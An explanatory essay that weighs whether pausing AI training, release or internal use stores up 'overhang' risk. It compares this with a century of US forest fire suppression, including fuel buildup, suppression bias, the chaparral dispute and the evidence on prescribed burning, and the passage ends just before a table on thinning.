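# Does Pausing AI Deployment Store Up Risk? The Comparison with Fire Suppression

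## What the fire comparison claims and what a pause holds back

An AI pause is a deliberate, temporary halt to some part of developing or releasing artificial intelligence. Campaigners and researchers have called for such pauses since 2023, and in 2026 some AI companies and the US government imposed a few, usually to gain time to test a model or secure it against theft. A standing objection is that the inputs to AI keep improving during a pause, so that when it ends, the technology will make in one jump the progress it would otherwise have made in steps, and people cope worse with jumps. The comparison with fire suppression in forests illustrates how that might happen.

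Many forests used to have frequent, low-burning fires that consumed dead needles, fallen branches and young trees before they could pile up. In *Fighting fire with flexibility*, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American environmental group, calls fire nature's way of keeping such fuel down. EDF holds that near-total suppression left many forests with fewer healthy trees and likely to burn hotter when they do burn. It also notes that, under the right conditions, a backcountry fire that crews do not contain at once can thin the fuel and restore the ecosystem. Foresters call the mass of burnable vegetation in a given area the fuel load. A prescribed burn is a fire they light on purpose, under chosen conditions, to reduce that load.

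In the AI version of the comparison, the small fires are the ordinary troubles that follow a modestly better model, such as a new kind of fraud or a run of break-ins through software flaws that nobody had noticed. These do real damage, but they also show people what the technology can do while it is still fairly weak, and people respond by patching software, changing their habits and writing laws. A pause prevents both the troubles and the responses. Meanwhile chips, training methods and unreleased models pile up like brush under the trees, until the pause lapses or fails and everything arrives at once in a society that has had no practice. The counterpart of the prescribed burn is staged release, which means giving a model to a small or selected group first and widening access in steps.

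The argument applies even if nobody was careless. Each fire that a crew puts out saves houses that day, but it also leaves fuel unburned. Years later, on a hot and windy afternoon, that fuel feeds a fire the crews cannot control, and nobody can trace the damage to any one of their earlier successes. If AI works the same way, a run of quiet years under a pause would be weak evidence that the pause was working, because those years would also be quiet if risk were building up.

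*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024), a philosophy paper, makes a similar argument using a rock climber who is bound to fall. Chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher before she falls, and a fall that would have been minor at four feet may now kill her. The paper then supposes that an AI system keeps growing more powerful, and that its first safety failure will be worse the more powerful the system has become. Any measure that merely postpones that failure makes it worse, so if all the paper's assumptions hold, it would be better not to take it.

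That is a lot of assumptions. The climber also differs from the forest, because she gains height by continuing to climb and the chalk stores nothing. The climbing argument therefore wouldn't apply to a pause that really stopped the climb, but the fire argument still would, because it holds that the restraint itself lets the load grow.

### Three different halts

"Pause" can mean a halt to training, to public release, or to a company's own use of a model in its research, and what accumulates depends on which of these stops. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, contains an example of each. It discusses AI legislation and the voluntary steps of Anthropic, the company he heads, which makes the Claude models.

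Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. This is a training pause, a halt to training more capable models. While it lasts, factories keep shipping chips and researchers can keep testing methods on small models. Models already on sale stay on sale, so the public, if anything, gets time to adapt to them.

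Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. During a release pause, training and internal use may continue, so the stock of finished, unreleased models grows. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the models a company uses itself and those it has released. In *Beware delaying public deployment*, Lifland (2026) worries mainly that this gap will widen. His example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that staff had been using since 24 February 2026 and that the general public still did not have four months later.

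*Cruxes for overhang*, from the research group AI Impacts, separates stopping training from stopping deployment for a similar reason. If only deployment stops, companies can still learn how to make stronger models, to the extent that they learn this from training. The two halts also hold back different benefits. Safety researchers could get most of what they need if companies shared unreleased models with them, but preparing society seems to require wide use. Frightening demonstrations might partly substitute for that use.

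The remaining restraint in Amodei's essay applies to Anthropic's internal use of its models. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the rule and criticizes it as hopelessly short. Amodei presents it as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. Chips accumulate during this wait too, as do methods that people and older models develop. Only the new model's contribution to that research is missing, and the company can start using it when the 14 days end.

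A rule like this does not by itself stop a company from selling the model in the meantime. Lifland wants companies to release a model to the public once it is nearly able to automate AI research, before using it for that work. He argues that a model that does the research shapes the goals of its successors, so the decisive moment comes inside the company, before anyone outside has seen the result.

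Amodei asks for slower AI development and does not himself call this a pause. He writes that stopping or pausing development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Pacing, in this sense, means deliberately slowing AI progress without stopping it, though it can include a short halt to one activity.

### What "overhang" means

The AI counterpart of fuel is usually called overhang, meaning capability that somebody could reach or release quickly once a restraint ends, because its inputs kept growing during the restraint. AI Impacts defines overhang more narrowly, as the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and had permission. Under that definition, one can measure overhang in factors of ten of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

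The idea is older than the proposals to pause. *Computing Overhang*, an entry in the Alignment Forum wiki, cites a 2012 essay by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", and defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to more readers. In this early version, computers got cheaper because programmers were slow to find the right software, not because anyone was holding it back. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* explains the worry that if plenty of hardware is available when the software arrives, there will probably be many powerful AIs as soon as there is one. If the software came early, it would need expensive machines, and powerful AI would stay rare for a while.

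Later writers mostly used "overhang" to discuss training AI rather than running it. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* objected that the old sense was still the important one, since GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had probably needed about 10,000 chips to train and could run on about eight. AI Impacts replied that the older usage had become less common but that the mismatch was worth noticing. A single training run could create a capability nobody had before and let anyone with the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) run many copies. This bears directly on a release pause because the developer has already paid the large cost of training, so wide use requires only the small cost of running the model.

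Hardware overhang builds up during a pause when chips become cheaper or more numerous while developers hold back large training runs. Heninger states the fear most plainly, in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. In Heninger's scenario, a worldwide ban stops all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then ends completely. Hardware has kept improving, so developers can immediately train systems with far more computing power than before. Capabilities then grow extremely fast, or jump, until they are back on their old trend. Supporters of a pause also take the problem seriously. In *Mitigating pause failures*, PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, notes that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, and expects this to continue unless the pause covers hardware research. At that rate, a dollar would buy four times as much computing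 power after Heninger's five years.

Capabilities might not return to the old trend after a pause. AI Impacts contrasts two simplified models. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and a company that resumes work climbs back to it. In the other, progress restarts at its old speed, so a pause delays it by the full length of the pause. AI Impacts places the truth somewhere between them and does not claim to know where. Catch-up is progress that is faster after a pause and recovers some or all of the lost time. The lasting delay is the lost time that catch-up never recovers. If a company stops for twelve months and settles seven months behind where it would have been, catch-up recovered five months and the lasting delay is seven.

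AI progress may not fully catch up after a pause. A team is better at a very large training run if it did one a tenth the size a year earlier. AI products also bring in revenue, investment, talent and data that pay for or improve the next model, and a pause interrupts this. AI Impacts therefore calls it "far too strong" to say flatly that slowing AI creates an overhang and faster progress later. Some ways of slowing AI, such as making computing power more expensive, would not leave cheap chips available for a later catch-up.

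Algorithmic overhang comes from better training methods that researchers have found but not yet used at full scale. AI Impacts doubts that a training pause would add to it faster by freeing staff from large runs to work on algorithms, because companies had no reason to neglect algorithms before the pause and some improvements only appear, or are only worthwhile, at large scale. If so, methods would still accumulate during a pause, but no faster than usual.

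Deployment overhang is AI capability that exists but the public has not yet encountered or adapted to. The closest existing term is "capability overhang", which OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. That gap would exist even if companies released every model as soon as they finished it, because people take time to learn what a new tool is for. A release pause adds models that nobody outside the companies has had the chance to learn about.

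### Five conditions

According to AI Impacts, a restriction on training would cause rapid progress later only if it ended suddenly or failed, and if developers could then catch up most of the way. The fire comparison adds the claims that the eventual release will do extra harm and that smaller, earlier releases would have helped. Five things must be true for delay to build up danger the way fire suppression builds up fuel.

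1. The stock grows while the restraint is in force. In a forest the stock is vegetation, and it grows because no fire consumes it. In AI it may be chips, methods or finished models, depending on what the pause stops, and the growth has to come on top of whatever existed when the pause began.

2. The stock persists. Brush that rotted away within a season would pose little danger however many fires the crews put out. Likewise, chips, methods and shelved models have to be still usable when the pause ends, and not worn out, out of date or committed to other work.

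3. The restraint ends suddenly. AI Impacts lists several ways this could happen to a cap on training, among them an expiry date, a court ruling, and a government's alarm at a foreign rival. A cap that rises a little each year would let the same stock out gradually, and so would a company that released its waiting models one at a time, weakest first.

4. One large release does more harm than the same total in small steps. If harm rose in simple proportion to the size of the jump, dividing the jump up would change nothing; the comparison needs a jump twice as large to do more than twice the harm. AI Impacts puts the choice as two years' worth of progress spread over two years, against two years of none followed by all of it in an instant.

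5. Small early releases reduce the stock or build up defences. A low fire does the former by burning fuel. An early AI release might shrink the deployment overhang by letting people get used to a model, or give defenders time to repair what it can break, but it must not add more to the stock than it removes: Lifland counts it as plausibly the biggest drawback of public release that rivals can use the model to speed up their own AI research.

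Staged release relies on the fifth condition holding. OpenAI used the phrase in 2019 for GPT-2, an early language model whose weights it published over nine months. According to *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company released a less powerful version first and looked for problems before releasing the full one. For models that customers use over the internet without holding the weights, the phrase has no precise definition, but it roughly means that a developer starts with limited access, fixes problems and then widens access. The post argues that this is unlikely to achieve much, because few releases advance the frontier far and small advances hardly need to be introduced gradually. A long release pause would weaken that objection, because the next model released would be further ahead of anything the public had used.

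## A century of fire suppression in American forests

The US Forest Service took charge of the national forests in 1905. In 1910, fires burned 3 million acres of Montana, Idaho and Washington in two days. Fires that August killed more than 90 people, including 78 firefighters, according to the National Interagency Fire Center's *The History of Wildland Firefighting*. Congress doubled the Forest Service's budget the next year. The Forest History Society's *U.S. Forest Service Fire Suppression* recounts that the agency's leaders became convinced that enough men and equipment could have prevented the disaster, and that only total suppression would prevent another. Three men who had fought the 1910 fires ran the agency from 1920 to 1938.

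Practice was looser than that for a long time. In *The Fire Suppression Policy of the U.S. Forest Service*, Loveridge (1944), an assistant chief of the agency, recalled supervisors who could send only a few men to a new fire. If the crew failed to put it out, they herded it towards low-value land and waited for the autumn rains. The official aim was to minimize the cost of firefighting plus the damage from fire, but nobody knew much about the damage, so officials saved on firefighting. By Loveridge's account, this did little general harm, except in 1910, while the weather stayed wet, but it turned dry around 1917. In six bad years between 1919 and 1934, fires burned an average of 980,000 acres a year in the western regions, compared with 353,000 in 1911–1916, and emergency spending was nearly twelve times as high.

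Foresters in the Southwest had meanwhile tried putting out every fire promptly, with little regard for the value of nearby land. The area burned there fell from about 18,100 acres a year in 1921–1925 to 6,300 in 1926–1930, and firefighting cost slightly less. These results were good, but five years was too short to reveal harm that takes decades to appear.

In 1935 the Forest Service's regional foresters and research directors unanimously recommended a new policy, which the chief, Ferdinand Silcox, issued on 7 May. It called for "fast, energetic and thorough suppression of all fires in all locations" whenever the weather might be dangerous. Crews were to control a fire within the first work period. If they failed, they were to plan each following day's attack to control it before ten o'clock the next morning, a deadline that gave the policy its name, the 10 a.m. rule. The conference had reasoned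 that fires on low-value land often spread into valuable timber, that one large fire often cost more to fight than many small ones, and that temporary staff would dither if they had to judge which fires mattered. Silcox was confident that costs plus losses would be lower in the long run. Loveridge lists eleven points from the discussion, and none mentions the fuel that the extinguished fires would have burned.

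Aircraft, parachuting firefighters and chemical retardants later let crews reach fires almost anywhere. Research in the 1960s increasingly showed that fire did forests some good, and the policy loosened. The National Park Service began allowing some natural fires to burn in 1968, according to Montana Free Press' *The Forest Service and fire*. The Forest Service modified its 10 am rule in 1971 and abandoned it in 1978. CalMatters' *What is the 10 am rule?* (2026) describes a recent turn back towards it. Several people in the wildfire field told CalMatters that drafts of a June 2025 executive order would have restored the rule. In July 2026 the agency's chief, Tom Schultz, told Congress that "every fire has a full-suppression strategy".

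### How fuel builds up in a dry conifer forest

The case that fire suppression lets fuel build up is strongest in dry forests of ponderosa pine and mixed conifers, where light fires used to clear the fuel every few years. Big old trees with thick bark usually survived with a scar, and the forest stayed open, with grass between widely spaced trees.

Once the fires stop, dead wood piles up and seedlings, often of species that fire would have killed, grow into thickets that compete with the old trees for water. The U.S. Forest Service also points to fuel ladders, which are small trees and shrubs whose foliage reaches from near the ground to the lower branches of the big trees. A fire can climb them into the treetops and become a crown fire, which kills trees that had survived dozens of surface fires.

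In *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries*, Wion, Stevens and colleagues (2026) used fire scars in the rings of more than 1,200 trees at 110 sites to trace the history of fire in the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico. They counted a year as a large fire year if at least a tenth of the sites had a scar from that year. Between 1508 and 1899 there were 102 large fire years, typically three years apart and never more than twelve. Then 78 years passed without a significant fire. At the earlier rate, that period would have had about 20 large fire years.

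Since 1995, fires have killed most or all of the trees on a quarter of this landscape of 240,000 hectares (a hectare is about 2.5 acres). The Las Conchas Fire of 2011 did so on 43,500 of the 61,000 hectares it burned. To check whether such fires could have happened before, the researchers randomly placed patches of severe fire like the modern ones across the map, thousands of times. Every arrangement destroyed some of the scarred trees that had survived for centuries, and on average it destroyed 38% of the sites within thirty years. Fires like these can hardly have been normal in the past, because they would have destroyed the record preserved in those trees.

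The Jemez forest may not grow back as it was. Conifer seeds do not travel far enough to reach the middle of a large burned patch, where shrubs resprout and take over. Later fires kill the young trees that do start to grow. If severe fires continue at their recent rate, Wion and colleagues expect half of the dry conifer forest to remain in 2055.

The last large fire year in the Jemez, however, was 1899, before the Forest Service existed. Livestock had eaten the grass that carried fires, and the settlers' government had stopped Indigenous people from burning. Firefighting prolonged an absence of fire that grazing and dispossession had helped to cause, so researchers often use the term "fire exclusion", which covers all three.

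Much of the West is still overdue for fire. *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests despite recent increases* (Parks, Guiterman and colleagues, 2025) compared modern fire maps with fire scars on trees at more than 1,800 sites. The fires of 2020, a record year by modern standards, burned 6% of the sites, which was the yearly average before 1880. Fires in 1748 burned 29%. The severity of today's fires, however, is unprecedented in many forests. *Nearly three-quarters of western US overdue for wildfires* (AGU, 2025) describes research from a meeting of the American Geophysical Union that put the overdue area at about 38 million hectares. Burning all of it within a decade would mean burning three times as much forest every year as burned in 2020.

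### Suppression bias

Firefighting also makes the average fire more severe even without extra fuel, because it removes mild fires and leaves the extreme ones. Crews can easily put out a slow fire on a damp day, but they can do little about one that a strong wind is driving through the treetops. In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) named this tendency suppression bias. Suppose ten fires start in a season and one of them is severe. If crews put out the nine mild ones, the only fire left is the severe one, even though it is no worse than it would have been anyway.

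The effects of suppression are hard to measure in real forests, because crews put out some fires even in remote wilderness, leaving almost no unsuppressed forest for comparison. Kreider and colleagues instead simulated fires, each starting on a random day of a 150-day season with its own sequence of winds and fuel moisture. They ran each fire under five conditions. In one, nobody fought it. In three others, crews arrived after four hours, two hours or one hour, and had more success against mild burning than against intense burning. In the fifth, which they called progressive suppression, crews let the fire burn at first and then worked hardest on the more intense burning, up to the intensity at which firefighting stops working.

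To separate the direct effect of suppression from that of fuel accumulation, the researchers simulated every fire as if no earlier fire had happened, so putting one out left no extra fuel for the next. In one set of 5 million fires, they held fuel constant and raised dryness through 25 levels, covering 240 years of projected climate change. In another set of 5 million, they held dryness constant and raised fuel through 25 levels, covering 240 years of accumulation. At any given level, the fires differed only in how crews fought them, so any difference in severity came from suppression. The researchers expressed this difference as the number of years of drying, or of fuel accumulation, that would make unfought fires equally severe.

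At maximum suppression, when crews arrived after an hour, the share of a fire that burned at high severity more than doubled on average. On a scale from 0 (unburned) to 3, mean severity rose by 0.21 points in the drying runs and 0.22 in the fuel runs.

| | No suppression | Maximum suppression | Progressive suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in mean severity, as years of drying | baseline | 102 years ahead | 17 years behind |
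| Change in mean severity, as years of fuel accumulation | baseline | 102 years ahead | 14 years behind |
| Time for burned area to double as the climate dries | 39 years | 14 years | 44 years |
| Time for burned area to double as fuel accumulates | 94 years | 19 years | 133 years |

It would be easy to misread the doubling times. Maximum suppression still reduced the total area burned. The area grew faster because it started so low: in mild conditions crews caught nearly everything, and as conditions worsened more and more fires were beyond them. Kreider and colleagues think this is hard on people too, since a society that is used to little fire has to adapt to a faster change. They add that people who meet only extreme fires are less likely to support letting mild ones burn. (An AI pause would have a similar bias only if it prevented minor accidents more reliably than major ones.)

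The direction of the effect follows almost directly from the assumption that crews do better against mild fires, which nobody disputes. The simulation adds an estimate of the effect's size, which depends on modelling choices. It uses a rate of drying from a scenario with very high greenhouse gas emissions; with slower warming, the same difference in severity would correspond to more than 102 years of warming. It also assumes that every fire has continuous, uniform fuel on a steady slope, and it does not model crews running short when many fires burn at once. Such a model cannot be used to determine how much of a particular fire's severity came from suppression bias.

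Crews in the United States contain 97 to 99% of fires before they reach 300 acres, and the largest 1% of fires make up about 98% of the area burned. A simulation of fire suppression produced a similar pattern. The largest 1% of fires made up 91% of the burned area under maximum suppression, but only 4% when nobody fought the fires.

Suppression bias and fuel accumulation call for somewhat different remedies. Removing fuel would not stop crews from putting out the mild fires that still started. Letting more of those fires burn, an approach called progressive suppression, would reduce the bias at once and also use up fuel. Kreider and colleagues concede that this approach is not always safe or practical, especially near houses, and that opportunities for it shrink as the climate dries.

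### Forests where little fuel was stored

The amount of fuel that suppression adds depends on how often the forest used to burn. The Jemez went 78 years without a significant fire and missed about 20. High-elevation forests typically went one to several centuries between fires, according to *Warming enabled upslope advance in western US forest fires*, so they might not have missed any in the same period. The California Fire Science Consortium points out that fuel also builds up slowly in these forests, which are cold and have short growing seasons. Fires there are more often severe, but the plants and animals may be better adapted to severe fire.

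Wion and colleagues, who document the damage in the Jemez, list several forests where fires that kill whole stands are historically normal, including high spruce–fir forests and lodgepole pine. Some lodgepole cones open only in the heat of a fire. CalMatters quotes the journalist Tim Egan, who attributes the Yellowstone fires of 1988 partly to timber that firefighters had kept from burning. But most of Yellowstone's forest is lodgepole pine, so it is a poor example of the harm that suppression does in ponderosa pine forests.

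The potential for severe fire has changed unevenly even within ponderosa pine forests. *Historical, Observed, and Modeled Wildfire Severity in Montane Forests* examined the middle elevations of Colorado's Front Range and found that 16% of the area, a little over half of the land where fires had once been mild, now has a higher potential for crown fire. On the rest of the land where fires had been mild, the paper's model predicted only surface fires, even in extreme weather.

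### The dispute over chaparral

Chaparral, the dense shrubland that covers many hills in southern California, burns in intense fires that kill all the vegetation above ground. Because no scarred trees survive, researchers can't use fire scars to date the fires of past centuries and have had to rely on maps, photographs and official records.

The argument began with Richard Minnich's comparison of fires on either side of the Mexican border. He used Landsat satellite images from 1972 to 1980 to map fires in southern California, where crews fought them hard, and in northern Baja California, where they mostly did not. About 8% of the shrubland burned on each side, according to the California Fire Science Consortium's *Fire Mosaics in Southern California and Baja California* (2011), a summary of Minnich's 1983 paper. But Mexico had twice as many fires, so they were smaller on average. Minnich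 concluded that fire management was the only significant difference that could explain this. In his account, frequent small fires had broken the Baja landscape into patches of different ages, and the young brush stopped fires from spreading. He argued that suppression in California had let patches of brush grow old at the same time, until they could fuel enormous fires.

If that is right, suppression should have left California with fewer fires, less area burned, older brush and larger fires. *Reexamining Fire Suppression Impacts on Brushland Fire Regimes* (Keeley, Fotheringham and Morais, 1999) checked these predictions against fire records for nine Californian counties, going back to at least 1910 in most of them. The number of fires per decade had risen. No county showed a significant fall in the number of fires or the area burned, and none showed an increase in average fire size. Huge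 fires were not new, as one had burned 24,000 hectares of Los Angeles County in 1878.

The brush was not getting older either. Keeley and colleagues calculated how long fires would take, at the average rate of burning, to cover an area equal to all the brush in a county. After 1950 this interval shortened in seven of the nine counties, falling from 44 years to 30 in Los Angeles County and from 121 to 34 in Ventura County. It lengthened in Santa Barbara and San Diego. Early officials probably failed to record many small fires, which would exaggerate the rise in the number of fires. But small fires contribute so little to the total area burned that the missing records can hardly explain the shorter intervals.

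So suppression had not kept fire out of the chaparral. People started more fires as the population grew, and crews roughly offset the increase. Keeley and colleagues think the greater danger is that brush burns too often and gives way to foreign grasses. They think firefighting helps prevent this. Later research described by AGU supports their view, finding that southern California's shrublands now have more fire than they did historically.

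Keeley and colleagues also tested the idea that young brush stops large fires. They examined every fire over 5,000 hectares in the Santa Monica Mountains between 1967 and 1996. Brush aged 11 to 20 years made up 38% of the area burned, more than twice the share of any older age class. The Santa Ana winds, which blow hot and dry from the interior and can exceed 100 kilometers an hour, push fire through brush of nearly any age.

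Keeley and Fotheringham (2001), in *Historic Fire Regime in Southern California Shrublands*, returned to the border comparison. Minnich's published map included two enormous Californian fires, from 1932 and 1970, that fell outside the satellite period. They came from US records that had no Mexican equivalent, and without those two fires the two sides of the border look much more alike. Minnich later used aerial photographs to argue that Baja had no large fires after 1920, but his photographs were 16 to 18 years apart, and he had not shown that he could spot the edges of an old fire without already knowing where it was.

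Southern California and Baja California differ in more than firefighting. The Santa Ana winds weaken south of the border. Parts of southern California get up to twice as much rain as similar elevations in Baja, and by one estimate Baja chaparral has 40% less cover than comparable stands to the north. Cattle graze much of the Baja chaparral. People in Baja also start up to five times as many fires, some of them on purpose to clear brush for grazing. Any of these differences could keep Baja's fires small, regardless of firefighting.

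Minnich continued the argument in *A probabilistic view of chaparral and forest fire regimes in southern California* (Minnich and Franco-Vizcaíno, 2009), which held that Californian fires used to spread for months, mostly in ordinary weather, and that those in Baja still do. This resembles suppression bias, and it could be partly true even if the theory about patches of young brush is wrong. The timing of the fires gives it some support. In the nine years Minnich studied, two-thirds of the area burned on the US side burned after 1 September, while only about a fifth of the Mexican fires came in the fall. But the Santa Ana winds blow in the fall and are stronger north of the border, which would produce the same contrast. Keeley and colleagues had also found that September was the peak month for burning in California both before and after 1950, so there is no sign that better firefighting moved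 the fires later in the year. On stored fuel, at least, the evidence strongly favors Keeley.

### Fuel or climate?

In the dry conifer forests, where fuel did build up, the climate was also becoming warmer and drier. Tree rings show that the recent fires in the Jemez were unlike earlier ones there, but tree rings alone cannot separate the effect of a denser forest from that of a hotter summer. Wion and colleagues attribute the fires to both.

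Several recent studies try to separate the effects of climate change from those of fuel buildup. Feng, Mickley and colleagues (2025), in *Large role of anthropogenic climate change in driving smoke concentrations*, attributed between 33 and 82% of the area burned in the western United States from 1992 to 2020 to human-caused climate change. The remainder can't simply be attributed to fuel, because dry weather does more harm where there is more to burn, so part of the damage needs both causes. The estimate also covers only the area burned, while the case against suppression is mostly about how severely the land burned.

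Warming can even reduce fuel. Erin Hanan and colleagues modelled the effects of climate change and fire suppression separately. UC Santa Barbara's *Climate Change and Fire Suppression* reports that climate change made fires less severe under some conditions, because plants in arid places grew less. The relative influence of the two causes varied even within a single watershed.

Evidence from California's giant sequoias challenges this explanation more directly. *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem* (2026) found no relationship between the number of years since a grove had last burned and the share of it that burned severely, and attributed the severity to hot, dry and windy weather instead. If fuel accumulation were the main cause, the groves that had gone longest without fire should have burned most severely. However, years without fire are only a proxy for fuel, because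 two groves that have gone unburned for the same time can contain very different amounts of it.

*Extreme Weather Magnifies the Effects of Forest Structure on Wildfire* (2025) used measurements of the forest itself, including tree density and the amount of ladder fuel. Dense, uniform stands with plenty of ladder fuel were more likely to burn severely under every type of ownership. Weather was about as consistent a predictor of severity, and extreme weather increased the effect of density. The state of the forest still mattered in extreme weather, though some fire researchers had feared it would not. These results suggest that thinning a dry forest, or burning it on purpose in milder weather, can still make the next wildfire less severe.

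## Prescribed burning and its escapes

Prescribed burning is the counterpart of staged release. Researchers have measured how well it works in forests, and the Forest Service has investigated escaped burns in detail.

### How foresters plan a burn

The U.S. Forest Service writes a plan of about twenty parts before it lights a fire. The central part is the prescription, which gives the range of weather and fuel conditions in which a crew may burn. The range has upper and lower limits because fire will not spread through damp fuel and very dry fuel burns too fiercely. The agency's *Gallinas-Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2022) describes a plan for part of the Santa Fe National Forest in New Mexico that allowed relative humidity between 12 and 60% and temperatures between 30 and 80°F. Wind could reach 25 miles per hour at 20 feet above the ground and 8 miles per hour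 at the height of the flames. The finest dead fuel, such as needles and small twigs, had to contain between 5 and 12% moisture.

Crews first clear a fireline, a strip without fuel, around the area they mean to burn. On the day of the burn, they burn a band just inside this line so that the main fire reaches blackened ground before it reaches the edge. A holding crew stands by for spot fires, small fires that embers start outside the line. Planners also assign contingency crews, who wait elsewhere and come if the holding crew cannot control the fire.

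The burn can be called off at several points. A local manager must authorize it. The burn boss, who runs the operation, then gets a forecast for the site, works through a go/no-go checklist and lights a test fire in a representative spot. If the test fire does not burn as intended, the crew puts it out. The New Mexico plan required weather readings every half hour during the burn if humidity neared 12%, and the crew planned to stop lighting if conditions left the prescription. If the people on hand cannot control a fire, the manager declares it a wildfire.

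### What burning does to later fires

*Low-intensity fires mitigate the risk of high-intensity wildfires in California's forests* (Wu, Sverdrup and colleagues, 2023) uses 20 years of satellite records covering 124,186 square kilometers, divided into squares one kilometer on a side. It compares squares that burned at low intensity in a given year with a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of squares that had not burned. The mix represents what would have happened to the burned squares without the fire. The researchers chose the weights so that it matched the burned squares in terrain, vegetation, weather and fire history over at least the previous eight years.

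In conifer forest, the burned squares were 64% less likely to burn at high intensity the following year (95% confidence interval 41 to 78%), and some protection lasted at least six years. The chance of a fire of any intensity fell by only 16%. In hardwood forest, the risk of high-intensity fire fell by about half, but there were fewer squares to study and the drop could have been due to chance.

Only 9.5% of forest fires in the records were prescribed burns. Most of the others were wildfires that burned mildly. Wu and colleagues assume that the two kinds affect a forest in much the same way, which earlier research on fuel supports. But a wildfire may burn mildly because of local conditions, and the comparison can adjust only for conditions that satellites and maps recorded.

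*Tamm review* (Davis, Peeler and colleagues, 2024) pooled 40 studies of deliberate treatments in conifer forests in the western United States. In each study, a wildfire had later reached treated land, and researchers had measured the damage there and on untreated land. Prescribed burning alone reduced severity by 62% on average. Among the studies that reported the weather, the benefit did not shrink significantly in stronger wind, greater heat or drier air. This is important given suppression bias, because a treatment that failed in extreme weather would be little help against the fires that crews cannot stop.

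The effect was smaller in the extreme fire season of 2020. *Effect of Recent Prescribed Burning and Land Management on Wildfire Burn Severity* (Kelp, Burke and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 treatments from the previous two years, averaging 55 acres, that later burned in 14 of the 2020 wildfires. The federal database gave each treatment's size and a single point for its location, so the researchers drew a circle of that size around the point and compared it with a surrounding ring of equal area. Burn severity was 16% lower inside the circles.

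That figure combines 115 treatments with fire, 60 mechanical ones and 11 others. The treatments with fire reduced severity by 27%. A circle also only roughly matches the shape of a burn, so it includes some land that never burned and leaves out some that did. For the smaller set of Californian burns with mapped boundaries, the reduction was 36%. Much of the remaining gap from the 62% that Davis and colleagues found may come from how severity was measured. Kelp and colleagues used satellite data, while many of the older studies measured scorched crowns, charred trunks or dead trees, and a given percentage means something different on each scale.

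### How much must burn, and how often

Fuel returns after a burn as needles and branches fall, shrubs resprout and new seedlings come up. Davis and colleagues found that treatments up to ten years old reduced fire severity by 66%, and older ones by 28%. The 28% figure is probably too high, because a quarter of the observations behind it mixed older treatments with younger ones. How fast the benefit fades depends on how quickly plants grow and how much fuel the treatment removed. Wu and colleagues therefore describe burning as periodic maintenance.

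Southwestern Australia has one of the longest records of large-scale prescribed burning. Boer, Sadler and colleagues (2011), in *Quantifying long-term regional scale impacts of prescribed burning on wildfire incidence*, summarized their 2009 study of 52 years of fires in the Warren Region, where widespread prescribed burning began in the 1960s. They estimated that about four hectares of prescribed burning a year spared one hectare a year from wildfire. The effect of a year's burning was no longer detectable after six years. Over six-year periods, the area of prescribed burning accounted for 71% of the variation in the area burned by wildfires, but only 24% of the variation in the number of wildfires.

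The region had more fire in total than it would have had without the program, because the program burned four hectares mildly for every hectare of wildfire it prevented. At that ratio, prescribed burning is worthwhile only if wildfire does much more harm per hectare, as it does in a dry conifer forest where wildfire kills most of the trees.

The ratio would differ elsewhere, because a burn helps its own hectare only if a wildfire arrives before the fuel grows back. Suppose wildfire burns 2% of a forest each year and a burn protects for six years. Only about one treated hectare in nine would meet a wildfire while still protected. The ratio improves when managers burn where wildfire is most likely, and because burned patches can also stop a fire from spreading to neighboring land.

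Prescribed burning is a similar gamble with smoke, because the crew's fire always produces some but prevents some only if a wildfire comes later. Kelp and colleagues estimated that an acre of prescribed burning gives off 17% as much fine-particle smoke as an acre of wildfire (*x*). Earlier treatment reduces the smoke from a later wildfire by 34% (*b*), and wildfire reaches 75% of treated land within eight years (*a*). If an acre of wildfire produces one unit of smoke, an untreated acre produces *a* units on average, and a treated acre produces *x* + *a*(1 − *b*). Treatment therefore reduces the expected smoke by *b* − *x*/*a*, as a share of the amount without treatment. These rounded values give a reduction of about 11%, while Kelp and colleagues report 14%.

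The saving disappears if wildfire reaches only half of the treated land, and the 75% may be too high. The researchers matched burns to later wildfires within 5 kilometers, so they may have counted near misses. They also applied the 34% over eight years, although they measured it on land treated at most two years earlier and the protection fades. On the other hand, their estimates leave out any wildfire that a burn prevented from spreading.

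California burns far too little for any of this to show up statewide. Crews burned 370 square kilometers in 2019, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Burning forests now means fewer mega fires later* (2023), while scientists say 80,000 square kilometers need treatment. At one burn every six years, protecting all of that would require burning more than 13,000 square kilometers a year, 36 times the 2019 total. The state has proposed treating 2,000 square kilometers a year on state and private land. By Wu and colleagues' arithmetic, that would keep about 10,000 of the state's roughly 125,000 square kilometers of forest protected at any time.

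### Thinning without fire

Prescribed burns make smoke and can escape, so an obvious alternative is to remove the fuel with saws and machines. Thinning crews cut small trees and the low branches that let fire climb, and leave the large old trees standing. This reverses much of the structural change that a century without fire caused in dry forests.

It works poorly by itself. This table gives the average reduction in wildfire severity for each treatment.

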